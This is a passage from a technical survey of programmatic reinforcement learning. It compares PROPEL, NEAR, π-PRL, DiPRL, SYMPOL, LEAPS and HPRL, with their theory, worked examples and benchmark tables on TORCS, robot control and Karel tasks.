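The O notation omits constants that depend on the task. If those constants and σ were 1, β were 0 and ε were 0.01, the bound would be 0.22 after 25 rounds and 0.14 after 100, and it would never fall below 0.10. More rounds cannot make up for a poor synthesizer or biased slopes, but these errors don't build up from round to round. The longer version of the bound contains a term proportional to ε/η, so projection errors do more harm when the steps are small. In the toy problem, the first round moved c by 0.4, and a synthesizer that missed by more than that could have undone the gain.

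The theorem's bound is relative to the best program and doesn't include the network's own performance, so it doesn't show how far the best program falls short of a network.

Another result concerns λ. The slope that PROPEL needs is the one at the program, but the network learns from the behaviour of the mixed policy. A small λ keeps the two close and reduces noise, at the price of some bias:

```
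expected regret  =  O( λ σ √(1/T + ε) + λ² L² )
```

L measures how quickly the slope of the cost changes from one policy to the next. At λ = 0 the network would have no influence and the program would never improve, yet λ = 0 seems the best choice under the formula, because halving λ halves the first term and quarters the second. The proof avoids this contradiction with a step size that grows in proportion to 1/λ, but that doesn't help in choosing λ for a real task.

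Verma's thesis tests the trade-off on TORCS by attaching a network to a fixed program. Its notation is reversed, with the network f and the program π mixed as f/(1 + λ) + λπ/(1 + λ), so a larger λ gives more weight to the program. Intermediate values of λ did well, but a rule that adjusted λ during training did best. It outperformed both the program alone and DDPG, and its results varied much less between runs than DDPG's.

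### Do the assumptions hold?

The theorem assumes that cost is convex over the space of policies, meaning that the cost of a weighted average of two policies never exceeds the same weighted average of their costs. Ordinary driving can violate this assumption. If one policy steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, both have low cost, but their average drives straight into it. Verma concedes that the assumption may be impossible to check for some tasks and that the guarantees can fail without it, but believes it usually holds, which the obstacle example suggests is optimistic.

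The set of programs must also be convex, meaning that every blend of two programs must be in the set. This holds in the toy problem, where the average of c = 2 and c = 3 is c = 2.5. It can fail for programs with `if` statements. If one program switches controllers at the centre line and another switches a metre to the left, their average has three zones, which a language limited to one `if` can't express. Verma and colleagues note that the set becomes convex if it includes policies that choose among programs at random. But PROPEL returns a single program, and choosing at random isn't the same as blending actions. For example, choosing left or right at random gets a driver around an obstacle, but averaging the two steering commands doesn't.

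For the slopes, the theory assumes that networks are dense in the joint space, meaning that some network can approximate any mixture of a program and a network arbitrarily closely. This is reasonable for networks of unlimited size, but Verma points out that a real implementation fixes the network's depth and width, and a network that is too small may violate the assumption.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers the average performance of the programs from all T rounds, whereas PROPEL returns only the last program. A user can easily fix this by testing each round's program and keeping the best one, which can't perform worse than the average.

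The projection error is harder to control. A second theorem bounds it in terms of the number of DAgger rollouts, but assumes a finite set of actions, chosen uniformly at random during training, and programs that are differentiable in their parameters. Steering doesn't fit the first assumption because it is continuous, and programs with `if` statements don't fit the last because their output jumps. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Verma and colleagues questioned the differentiability assumption. The bound also depends on σ, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the length of the episode. For a race with thousands of decisions per lap, the theory helps identify which errors matter but gives little assurance about the result.

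### Lap times and crashes

Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL on five TORCS tracks with 25 seeds each. They took the best lap time from a three-lap race and reported the median over the seeds, counting a crash as an infinitely long lap. DDPG trained for 600 episodes on each track. The team ran PROPEL with two policy languages, PID programs like those of NDPS and regression trees, which choose an action through a series of threshold tests. The baseline for the trees was VIPER, which extracts a decision tree from a fixed network.

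Each entry below gives the median lap in seconds and the share of seeds that crashed. "Crash" means that more than half did.

| Agent | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 312.92 / 0% | 322.59 / 0% | 244.19 / 0% | 340.29 / 0% | 402.89 / 0% |
| DDPG network | 78.82 / 24% | 89.71 / 28% | 101.06 / 40% | crash / 68% | crash / 92% |
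| NDPS program | 108.25 / 24% | 126.80 / 28% | 163.25 / 40% | crash / 68% | crash / 92% |
| VIPER tree | 83.60 / 24% | 87.53 / 28% | 110.57 / 40% | crash / 68% | crash / 92% |
| PROPEL program, from the controller | 93.67 / 4% | 119.17 / 4% | 147.28 / 12% | 124.58 / 16% | 256.59 / 16% |
| PROPEL tree, from the controller | 78.33 / 4% | 79.39 / 4% | 109.83 / 16% | 118.80 / 24% | 236.01 / 36% |
| PROPEL program, from a DDPG network | 97.76 / 12% | 108.06 / 8% | 140.48 / 48% | crash / 68% | crash / 92% |
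| PROPEL tree, from a DDPG network | 78.47 / 16% | 85.46 / 4% | crash / 56% | crash / 68% | crash / 92% |

On the three tracks where most networks finished, the PROPEL programs that began from the controller were 6% to 13% faster than the NDPS programs. They were still 19% slower than the network on G-Track and 46% slower on Aalborg. Part of their lead over NDPS comes from crashing less often. These comparisons use the median of 25 seeds, which is the 13th fastest. On Aalborg, 22 PROPEL programs finished but only 15 NDPS programs did, so the NDPS median is close to the time of its slowest finisher.

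The programs changed less than you might expect from the lap times. In the acceleration program that Verma and colleagues give for PROPEL, at least, the extra rounds mostly retuned the constants. The program has the same structure as the one from NDPS, but its engine-speed targets are 0.45 and 0.39 instead of 0.44 and 0.40, and its three multipliers are slightly different. The zone around the centre line where the higher target applies is eleven times as wide.

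The trees were faster than the PID programs on every track, and on E-Road PROPEL's tree was ten seconds faster than the network. However, the trees crashed more often on the three harder tracks. According to Verma's thesis, a more expressive language increases the computation needed for every projection, while a tree takes little computation to fit but is harder to read and verify.

On Ruudskogen and Alpine-2, PROPEL was the only learning method whose policies finished for most seeds. Networks can also complete these tracks when trained with a different reward. Rajabpour and colleagues halved the forward-speed term of the reward, which produced more cautious drivers, and trained 15 networks on Aalborg. Only four learned to complete it, but all four also completed Ruudskogen and Alpine-2. The networks' crashes in the table are therefore partly due to a reward that encouraged them to drive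 too fast.

### The effect of the starting point

The hand-written controller was very slow but never crashed on any track. PROPEL therefore began with a policy that could already finish the race, which neither DDPG nor NDPS had. Reviewers of the submission by Verma and colleagues asked whether the method could learn without this advantage, and whether it could improve on a DDPG network.

Alternating between network and program made programs faster and sometimes safer, judging by the last two rows of the table. A PROPEL run that starts from a DDPG network begins just as NDPS does and then continues, so comparing the two shows what the extra rounds contribute. The median lap time fell by 10% on G-Track, 15% on E-Road and 14% on Aalborg. Crashes fell by half on G-Track and by more than two thirds on E-Road, but rose from 10 seeds to 12 on Aalborg. On Ruudskogen and Alpine-2, where DDPG usually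 failed, the crash ratios were identical to DDPG's. Some of the gain may also come from extra training, since PROPEL trains further networks after the first.

Starting from the network gave faster programs than starting from the controller on E-Road and Aalborg. The controller mainly improved reliability, and it's unclear how much of that improvement required the alternation. In Verma's experiment with λ, a network attached to a fixed program outperformed DDPG with much less variation, even though the experiment never turned the mixture back into a program. The published comparisons don't include a direct test, which would start DDPG and NDPS from the same controller.

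Two smaller tasks give better evidence for the alternation itself, because DDPG learned both of them reliably. One is a version of MountainCar with continuous actions, and the other is Pendulum, in which the agent swings a pendulum up and keeps it upright. Verma and colleagues report these average scores over 25 seeds, where higher is better:

| Agent | MountainCar | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Starting controller | 0.59 | −875.53 |
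| DDPG network | 97.16 | −132.70 |
| NDPS program | 66.98 | −435.71 |
| PROPEL program | 95.63 | −187.71 |

NDPS had a good oracle but still scored 30 points below it on MountainCar and 303 below it on Pendulum. PROPEL, with a similar language, came within 2 points of the network on MountainCar and 55 on Pendulum. Most of the distillation gap was therefore avoidable, and the limits of the language can explain only a small part of it. A good starting point can't explain PROPEL's result on MountainCar either, since the controller it started from scored close to zero.

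## Can gradient descent choose the structure of a program?

NDPS and PROPEL train their networks by gradient descent, but they find the program itself by generating candidates and comparing them, because a program's text has no gradient. A neural relaxation replaces the program, or its unfinished parts, with a differentiable stand-in that gradient descent can train. Such methods have found good programs without an oracle. But turning the stand-in back into an ordinary program can ruin the policy, and the methods for control tasks have so far chosen among only a few structures.

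### Softening a hard test

The CartPole program pushes right when `angle + spin > 0`. Suppose the test is `c * (angle + spin) > 0` instead. Moving c from 4 to −4 turns the good program into the useless one, and the behaviour flips all at once as c passes zero. The flip becomes gradual if the policy pushes right with probability σ(c × (angle + spin)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When angle and spin add up to 0.5, that probability is 0.88 at c = 4, 0.62 at c = 1, 0.50 at c = 0 and 0.12 at c = −4, so gradient descent now has a slope to follow.

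The sigmoid lets gradients set the constants inside a test, but choosing whether to include that test in the program means choosing between grammar rules, which needs a separate relaxation.

### Putting networks in the gaps

One option is to write part of the program and use neural networks in place of the rest. Shah, Zhan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics*, call this method NEAR, short for neural admissible relaxation. It starts from an empty program and applies one grammar rule at a time. Each rule adds a penalty, which favours short programs. The search looks for the finished program with the lowest sum of rule penalties and prediction error.

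A program's error can't be measured until the program is finished, and by then the search has already made the important choices. NEAR therefore estimates the error of a partial program by filling each gap with a small neural network and training the networks together with the constants already in the program. The error that remains after training is the estimate, h. Adding g, the penalty for the rules applied so far, gives the partial program's score, f = g + h.

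In this invented example, a program has to recognize when one mouse is sniffing another. Each rule adds a penalty of 0.05, and a question mark stands for a gap in the program.

| Program | Rules so far (g) | Error, or estimated error (h) | Total (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `distance` | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| `average(?)` | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| `position * ?` | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| `position * speed` | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
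| `position * distance` | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The first step produces the first three rows. A*, a classic search algorithm, always continues from the program with the lowest total, so it fills the gap in `position * ?` and gets the last two rows. The lowest total is now 0.30, and it belongs to a finished program, so A* returns that program. It never fills the gap in `average(?)`, because every way of finishing that program should have a total of at least 0.35.

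This reasoning is sound only if the estimate is never too high. A heuristic is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost, which is the cost of the extra rules plus the error of the best finished program. A large enough network can imitate whatever program might have filled the gap, so its error should be no higher than that program's, and the extra rules can only add cost. Real networks are finite and training is imperfect, so Shah and colleagues settle for a weaker property:

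```
h(u)  ≤  J(u) + ε      for every partial program u
```

J(u) is the true remaining cost and ε is the largest overestimate of it. A* then provably returns a program whose total cost is within ε of the best. Suppose `average(speed)` had an error of 0.05, but the network in `average(?)` was too small to reach an error that low. The true remaining cost would be 0.10 but the estimate would be 0.30, so ε would be 0.20. A* would return a program with a total cost of 0.30 and miss one with a total of 0.15, which is a bad miss, but the difference of 0.15 is within the guarantee.

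Shah and colleagues also tried branch and bound, which keeps the best finished program so far and discards any partial program with a higher f. In the example, finding the program with a total of 0.30 would rule out `average(?)` immediately.

Networks that are too small overestimate the error. If they are so powerful that they fit the data whatever the rest of the program looks like, every estimate is near zero and doesn't help the search choose between programs. For the mouse data, Shah and colleagues used networks of 6 to 15 units and kept only eight partial programs at a time. That limit saves a lot of computation, but it means the guarantee no longer holds.

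### Classifying mice, flies and basketball players

All of NEAR's tests were sequence classification, in which a program labels recordings of movement, and none involved control. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over three trials. An F1 score has a maximum of 1 and is lower when a classifier misses true cases or raises false alarms.

| Method | Mice: sniffing | Mice: no notable action | Fruit flies: seven actions | Basketball: who has the ball |
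|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | 0.221 | 0.762 | 0.863 | 0.857 |
| Best of three other searches | 0.338 | 0.768 | 0.868 | 0.853 |
| NEAR with A* | 0.369 | 0.764 | 0.885 | 0.918 |
| NEAR with branch and bound | 0.446 | 0.768 | 0.892 | 0.903 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.481 | 0.785 | 0.964 | 0.950 |

NEAR did clearly better on basketball and slightly better on the flies. On the second mouse task, simpler searches did just as well. The gap was largest on sniffing, but the A* version's results there had a standard deviation of 0.114 across trials, several times its lead over the best simpler search.

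Using NEAR for control would take a lot of computation. A classifier learns from a fixed set of labelled recordings, and on most of these tasks the networks filling the gaps in a partial program needed only six passes through that set. A control policy creates its own data, so every partial program would need its own round of reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues left this extension for future work.

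### Putting every program in one tree

It is also possible to train all the programs together, once. Cui and Zhu (2021), in *Differentiable Synthesis of Program Architectures*, did this for classification by giving every choice between grammar rules a set of trainable probabilities. On the basketball data, their method found the same program structure as NEAR with A*, in 175 minutes instead of 553. On the sniffing task, its best program multiplied a function of the mice's positions by a function of the distance between them, and came within 0.006 of the recurrent network's F1 score.

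Qiu and Zhu brought the idea to control in a method called π-PRL, which needs no oracle. Its policy language has two rules:

```
E ::= C  |  if B then C else E
B ::= c0 + c1 * x1 + ... + cn * xn >= 0
```

C is a controller and x1 to xn are sensor readings. A derivation tree holds every program the grammar can build up to a chosen depth. Wherever the grammar offers a choice, the tree has a trainable weight for each option, and the softmax function turns these weights into probabilities by dividing each exp(w) by their sum. The output of E is the average of the options' outputs, weighted by these probabilities. The `if` statements are soft too:

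```
output of (if B then C else E)  =  σ(B) · C  +  (1 − σ(B)) · E
```

B is the value on the left of the `>=` sign. Suppose the tree has to choose between a single controller and an `if` statement, with weights of 0 and 0.85, which give probabilities of 0.30 and 0.70. In some situation, the single controller outputs 0.20. The `if` statement's two controllers output 0.50 and −0.50, and σ(B) is 0.9, so the statement outputs 0.9 × 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.40. The tree as a whole outputs 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.34. This output changes smoothly with every number in the calculation, so it has a gradient with respect to each of them.

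Training works as follows:

1. Run the whole tree in the environment as if it were one policy, and collect rollouts.
2. Use policy gradient to improve the constants in the tests and controllers, keeping the grammar weights fixed.
3. Use policy gradient to improve the grammar weights, keeping the constants fixed.
4. Repeat until the reward stops rising.
5. Extract a program by walking down the tree from the root and keeping the likeliest option at each choice.
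6. Train the extracted program's constants further, starting from the values they had in the tree.

### How well did the extracted programs do?

Qiu and Zhu's main tests used simulated robots with ready-made skills. For the four-legged Ant, the skills were four neural networks trained beforehand to walk up, down, left and right, and each controller C was a weighted mixture of them. The table shows how far the robot, or the object it was pushing, ended from the goal, as a percentage of the starting distance, averaged over ten seeds.

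| Task | π-PRL program | Neural network with the same skills | Program imitating that network | π-PRL program without skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 10% | 11% | 33% | 87% |
| Ant, random goal | 14% | 12% | 42% | 95% |
| Cheetah over hurdles | 3% | 43% | 67% | 57% |
| Arm pushing an object | 9% | 16% | 26% | 36% |

Training on reward removed the distillation gap in all four tasks. However, the programs relied on neural skills for the difficult work of moving the legs, and without those skills the Ant barely approached its goals (last column). Some tasks also needed very little structure. One program that cleared the hurdles had no `if` statement and mixed 95% of the running skill with 5% of the jumping skill.

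π-PRL did better without skills on eight standard control tasks, where each controller was a linear function of the sensor readings. Averaged over three runs, its programs matched the neural oracle or came within 5% of it on seven of them. On the eighth, HalfCheetah, they scored 10,773 against 14,627. Programs that imitated the oracle fell to 3,569 on HalfCheetah and also lost more than half of the return on Hopper. Qiu and Zhu tried their own implementation of PROPEL as well, and it did not improve much on plain imitation, unlike in the tests by Verma and colleagues.

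The `if` statements in these programs stay soft after extraction, unlike those in ordinary programs. Several linear controllers can therefore act at once, in proportions set by sigmoids, which makes the program close to a small neural network. This blending helps performance, but a reader can't assume that only one branch is in control.

### What extraction deletes

Extraction (step 5) changes a policy that was already working. In the example above, the tree outputs 0.34. Keeping only the `if` statement changes the output to 0.40, and then replacing its sigmoid with a hard test changes it to 0.50.

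Early results suggested that keeping only the likeliest option at each choice could seriously hurt performance. When Cui and Zhu did this, the F1 score on the sniffing task was 0.272. Keeping two options and then searching among the remaining programs raised it to 0.458. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) showed a similar loss on the Pendulum task when soft decision trees were converted to ordinary ones after training.

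Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, worked out how large the loss can be. Let m be the total probability of everything that extraction deletes. In a given situation, let Q_keep be the expected return if the retained program picks the next action and the tree picks all the later ones, and let Q_del be the same for the deleted programs, on average. Extraction moves a share m of the probability from the deleted programs to the retained one, so for this single decision the expected return changes by m × (Q_keep − Q_del). The performance-difference lemma adds up these changes over all the decisions in an episode:

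```
J(program) − J(tree)  =  1/(1 − γ) · E[ m · (Q_keep − Q_del) ]
```

J is the expected discounted return, and the average is over the situations the extracted program visits. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front is 100. If extraction deletes programs that held half the probability, and those programs were better by 1 in every situation, J falls by 50.

There are two ways to reduce this loss. The deleted programs could be no better than the retained one, which is hard to arrange, or m could be small. To make m small, Hu and colleagues use the entropy of the tree's probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread:

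```
H  =  − Σ p log p
```

H is zero when one program has all the probability, and it is highest when all programs are equally likely. It is also the average of −log p, weighted by p. No value of −log p is smaller than the one for the likeliest program, so the average can't be smaller either, and H ≥ −log p_max. Rearranging gives p_max ≥ exp(−H). Extraction keeps the likeliest program and deletes the rest, so

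```
m  =  1 − p_max  ≤  1 − exp(−H)
```

The table applies this to a tree with three programs, where the deleted ones are again better by 1.

| Probabilities | Entropy H | Limit on m | Actual m | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2 |

### Making the tree commit during training

DiPRL uses the same kind of tree as π-PRL but penalizes entropy during training, so that the tree has nearly settled on one program before extraction. The tree may settle on a poor program if this happens too early, and it loses good branches at extraction if it happens too late. DiPRL therefore sets a small target for the entropy. The penalty starts close to zero, grows while the entropy is above the target and shrinks when it is below.

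This adjustment made a large difference on DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With a fixed penalty of 0.01, the tree scored 0.62 and the program 0.13. With the adjustable penalty, both scored 0.95. When Hu and colleagues set the target to zero, the program's score fell to 0.61.

Their main comparison covers nine tasks with three seeds each. These are the average scores on three of the harder ones:

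| Policy | DoorKey | Ant CrossMaze | HalfCheetah Hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| π-PRL: the tree | 0.63 | 363 | 250 |
| π-PRL: extracted program | 0.32 | −506 | −849 |
| π-PRL: after fine-tuning | 0.66 | −224 | −444 |
| DiPRL program | 0.95 | 220 | 724 |
| Neural network (PPO) | 0.97 | −657 | −780 |

Fine-tuning made up for the loss on DoorKey, at least on average, but not on the two robot tasks. DiPRL's programs did much better on all three, but in the maze its program still scored well below the π-PRL tree, so committing to one program lowered the score there. The choice of method mattered less on easier tasks. The π-PRL and DiPRL programs all reached the maximum of 500 on CartPole, and on LunarLander the fine-tuned π-PRL program scored 257 against DiPRL's 260.

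The maze result is hard to reconcile with Qiu and Zhu's, whose extracted programs recovered the tree's performance and ended at 10% of the starting distance. Hu and colleagues' fine-tuned π-PRL programs ended 4.4 units from the goal on average, and the goals in Qiu and Zhu's maze lie only 8.5 to 12 units from the start. Shorter training may explain part of the difference. Qiu and Zhu's search took about 5 million steps to converge in the maze, with 3 million more for fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues gave each method 5 million steps in total, and π-PRL spent half of them on fine-tuning. A tree with less time to converge probably has more probability left for extraction to delete. Qiu and Zhu also kept the sigmoids soft, whereas Hu and colleagues replaced them with hard tests. Their experiment shows that extraction can destroy a policy, but this may happen less often than it suggests when π-PRL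 trains to convergence.

The HalfCheetah column shows a loss that the entropy bound doesn't cover. Before extraction, the π-PRL tree's entropy was only 0.4% of the maximum, so there was almost nothing to delete, yet the score fell by about 1,100. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the hard tests. DiPRL's entropy penalty doesn't push the sigmoids toward 0 or 1 either, so the theory doesn't explain why DiPRL's program did so well on this task.

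### Keeping the tests hard throughout

If the policy is an ordinary program during training, no program has to be extracted afterwards. SYMPOL, Marton and colleagues' method, trains a decision tree this way. To pick an action, the tree computes a sigmoid at each test and rounds the result to 0 or 1, so only one branch is active. The gradient descent update ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the sigmoid. This trick, called the straight-through operator, gives only an approximate gradient, but the policy that collects the reward is the one the user gets.

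The drawback is instability, because changing a test near the top of the tree can send many situations down a different path. Marton and colleagues reduce the problem by collecting more experience between updates as training goes on. SYMPOL starts from a full tree of fixed depth, so gradient descent chooses what each test reads and where it splits. Pruning then removes the redundant branches. The trees average about 50 nodes and performed about as well as neural networks in most of the test environments.

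*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), a framework for scheduling problems, also uses hard tests, but it chooses the program's architecture in an outer optimization and finds the best constants for that architecture in an inner one. New tests start with random constants, so the inner optimization has to learn them from scratch.

### Which languages can be relaxed?

The main gain from relaxation is that each rollout helps train many programs. Local search runs a candidate program, records its return and discards the rest of the data. In a derivation tree, the same data improve all the programs that share the tree. Qiu and Zhu compared π-PRL, which finds a program's structure and trains it, with training from scratch when the right structure is already known. In the maze, π-PRL took 8 million steps and training the known structure took 4 million. On the other three robot tasks, π-PRL took fewer steps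 than training the known structure.

That comparison involves very few structures. In the grammar of π-PRL and DiPRL, the first branch of an `if` is always a controller and only the `else` part can grow, so a program is a chain of tests. The only structural choice is the length of the chain, and Hu and colleagues allow six depths. Training all six programs separately, at 4 million steps each, would take about 24 million steps in the maze, three times as many as π-PRL needed, but would require no relaxation or extraction. Gradient descent has therefore chosen structures for control only where it was also possible to try them all.

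Richer grammars are harder to relax because the tree grows quickly. With k grammar rules, at most m gaps per rule and depth d, running the tree can require on the order of (km)^d operations. Cui and Zhu's classification language has ten rules with up to three gaps each, which gives 810,000 at depth 4 and 729 million at depth 6. They made this manageable by sharing parts of the tree between programs and by growing it in stages, discarding unlikely options along the way. Without staged growth, their method ran out of memory on the fruit fly data.

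Every construct in the language also needs a smooth version. Arithmetic is already smooth, a sigmoid can replace each comparison, and a `fold` over a fixed number of past readings is just a longer formula. A `while` loop is harder to make smooth, because a soft test would leave the program partly inside the loop and partly past it, and the next action would depend on both. Karel's tests, such as `frontIsClear`, are true or false and contain no constants for a gradient to adjust. DiPRL's language has no loops, and Hu and colleagues warn that on tasks that need them, DiPRL may produce a readable program that performs worse than the best one.

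## Is it better to search a learned space of programs or the programs themselves?

Gradient descent can't directly optimize a program made of loops and yes-or-no tests. One response is to train a network that turns every program into a list of numbers, called a vector, and then search among the vectors. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach as LEAPS, which outperformed neural policies on most of its test tasks. Three years later, Carvalho and colleagues showed that plain hill climbing on syntax trees, with no training stage, did at least as well on every task and much better on the hard ones. All these results come from Karel, where programs are short and testing one takes very little computation.

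### The robot and its ten tasks

Karel began as a teaching tool for beginner programmers. The robot occupies one cell of a walled grid and faces in one of four directions. Its programs can check for a wall directly ahead, to the left or to the right, and for a marker in the current cell, but they have no access to the rest of the grid or to the robot's coordinates. In a task called TopOff, the robot starts in the bottom left corner and must add a marker to every cell of the bottom row that already has one. Trivedi and colleagues wrote this solution by hand:

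```
while frontIsClear:
    if markersPresent:
        putMarker
    move
```

The `while` line repeats everything below it until the robot has a wall in front of it. The `if` line runs `putMarker` only if the current cell has a marker. Then the robot moves on, whether or not it put anything down. The loop ends in the last cell without checking it, which does no harm because that cell never has a marker in this task. The program doesn't count cells, so it works for a row of any length.

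Trivedi and colleagues designed the first six tasks below. *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) added the last four as a harder set.

| Task | What the robot must do |
|---|---|
| StairClimber | reach a marker on a staircase without leaving the stairs |
| Maze | reach a marker in a random maze |
| TopOff | add a marker to each marked cell in the bottom row |
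| FourCorners | put a marker in each corner |
| Harvester | pick up a marker from every cell |
| CleanHouse | pick up ten markers along the walls of a house with many rooms |
| DoorKey | pick up a marker that opens a door, then reach a goal behind it |
| OneStroke | visit every cell without entering any cell twice |
| Seeder | put one marker in every cell |
| Snake | collect 20 markers without touching a body that grows each time |

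The maximum return is 1. Most tasks give partial credit, such as 0.25 for each corner, but Maze and StairClimber give a reward only for reaching the marker.

### How LEAPS turns programs into vectors

LEAPS trains on example programs made by applying the grammar's rules at random. A statement becomes two statements in a row 50% of the time, a single action 20%, a `while` loop 15%, an `if` 8%, an `if`–`else` 4% and a `repeat` 3%. Trivedi and colleagues generated 50,000 different programs this way, none of them aimed at any task, and used 35,000 for training. The programs averaged 17.9 tokens (words and brackets of the program text), and the longest had 44.

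Two networks then learn to compress and rebuild these programs. An encoder reads a program token by token and produces a vector of 256 numbers, and a decoder writes a program from the vector. A syntax checker blocks any token that would break the grammar. The pair forms a variational autoencoder. "Variational" means that the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. It therefore has to rebuild the same program from anywhere in a small cloud of vectors. Training minimizes

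```
loss  =  −log p(program | z)  +  β · KL(cloud ‖ standard normal)
```

where z is the vector drawn. The left-hand term is small when the decoder gives the original program a high probability. The KL term measures how far the cloud is from a standard normal distribution. For one number with mean m and spread s, it equals ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²), which is zero at m = 0 and s = 1 and grows if the cloud drifts away or shrinks to a point. This keeps the clouds packed together, so a random vector is likely to land near a sensible program. Trivedi and colleagues set the weight β to 0.1.

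This loss compares only text, and text is a poor guide to behaviour. `repeat(2): move` and `move move` look different but do the same thing. LEAPS therefore adds two losses that concern what the robot does:

- LEAPS runs the original program and the rebuilt one from the same starting point and measures how much of the longer run passes before they differ. If one robot does move, move, turn left, move and the other does move, move, turn right, move, the score is 2/4 = 0.5. Running a program has no gradient, so a policy-gradient method has to raise this score.
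- An additional network, the executor, receives the vector and the robot's situation and has to predict the program's next action. It can do this well only if the vector contains information about behaviour. This loss does have a gradient, which also trains the encoder.

The executor was mostly responsible for placing programs with similar behaviour near each other. On held-out programs, the average behaviour match between programs with nearby vectors was 0.22 with the text loss alone. It stayed at 0.22 when Trivedi and colleagues added the rebuilt-program loss, and rose to 0.28 when they added the executor instead. Even at 0.28, programs with nearby vectors usually start to behave differently early in a run. Liu and colleagues later dropped the rebuilt-program loss because it slowed training and brought no significant gain.

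### One update of the cross-entropy method

According to Rajabpour and colleagues, the premise of LEAPS is that searching this latent space is easier than searching the programs. The search still has no gradient, because a vector's return depends on decoding it and running the resulting program. LEAPS uses the cross-entropy method, which needs only the returns:

1. Start from a vector, the centre.
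2. Add random noise to the centre many times, to get a population of vectors.
3. Decode each vector, run the program and record its return.
4. Keep the few vectors with the highest returns, called the elites.
5. Average the elites, weighted by return, to get the new centre, and go back to step 2.

Here is one update on FourCorners, with invented vectors of two numbers instead of 256. The centre is (0.2, −0.1), and the two best vectors are the elites.

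| Vector | Return | Elite? |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.1) | 0.75 | yes |
| (0.1, −0.4) | 0.25 | yes |
| (−0.1, 0.3) | 0 | no |
| (0.3, −0.2) | 0 | no |

The weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the new centre is

```
0.75 · (0.5, 0.1) + 0.25 · (0.1, −0.4)  =  (0.40, −0.025)
```

The search moves to the average point regardless of how the program there scores. Averaging makes sense when nearby points decode to programs with similar scores, but a point between two good programs may decode to a bad one.

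Trivedi and colleagues ran their searches with populations of 8 to 64 vectors for up to 1,000 rounds, and published the best program from each round of one StairClimber search. From round 8 on, each of these programs consisted of two `while` loops, and the search changed only the tests and actions inside them. The last change swapped `move` and `turnLeft`, which an edit to the program text could have done directly.

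Over five seeds, LEAPS solved StairClimber and Maze completely, and its programs for these tasks also worked on 100 × 100 grids. *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* attributes much of their advantage over networks on these larger grids to the experimental set-up. LEAPS averaged 0.81 on TopOff, 0.45 on FourCorners and 0.18 on CleanHouse, better than any of the neural policies. On Harvester it scored 0.45, against 0.90 for a network that received the whole grid. Trivedi and colleagues' own solution to Harvester is longer and more complex than most of the training programs. On TopOff, LEAPS found a program that adds a marker three times and stops, because a row has three markers on average. It didn't find the four-line loop above.

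### Composing several programs

Liu and colleagues saw two causes for these failures. LEAPS can hardly produce a program longer or more complex than its training examples, and it scores each program as a whole, so a good opening gets no credit if the rest of the program fails. Their method, hierarchical programmatic reinforcement learning (HPRL), trains another network, the meta-policy, which receives the state of the grid and outputs a vector as its action. The vector is decoded into a program, which runs until it finishes or has taken 100 actions. The meta-policy then receives the reward and picks the next vector. The solution is the sequence of decoded programs. Because the reward comes after each program, training can credit the program that earned it.

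HPRL scored 1.00 on all six of the original tasks. Part of its gain over LEAPS came from better training examples. Liu and colleagues generated a million programs and removed those that repeat themselves or undo their own actions. Retraining LEAPS on this collection raised its Harvester score from 0.45 to 0.82, which accounts for most of the gain on that task. On CleanHouse, the retrained LEAPS scored only 0.28, so nearly all of the improvement there came from composing programs.

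HPRL combines programs to produce longer solutions, but this helped less than one might expect. Liu and colleagues tested how well HPRL and LEAPS could reproduce the behaviour of long lists of actions, with HPRL using five programs per solution. At 25 tokens, both scored about 0.6 out of 1. At 100 tokens, HPRL scored 0.26 and LEAPS 0.13.

HPRL's meta-policy also receives the whole grid as input before choosing each program, whereas Karel programs lack this view. The sequence of programs can therefore change with the starting position. If it does, the policy that achieved the score is a neural network calling short programs, and no single program can replace it.

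### Climbing the programs directly

Carvalho and colleagues suspected that the latent space made the search no easier. They tested hill climbing on syntax trees, trying 250 random edits per round and restarting whenever none helped. They drew programs with the same grammar probabilities as LEAPS and kept its limit of 45 tokens, so that both approaches searched the same kinds of program. They used 32 seeds, with a limit of a million programs per seed and 16 starting grids per task.

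They also wrote a stronger search for the latent space, cross-entropy beam search (CEBS), which keeps the 16 best vectors and explores around each one instead of averaging them. The table gives average returns. The figures for LEAPS and HPRL come from their own papers or from Carvalho and colleagues. The random column comes from Liu and colleagues, who drew 1,000 programs from their latent space and kept the best.

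| Task | Best of 1,000 random | LEAPS | HPRL | CEBS | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.60 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FourCorners | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.17 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CleanHouse | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
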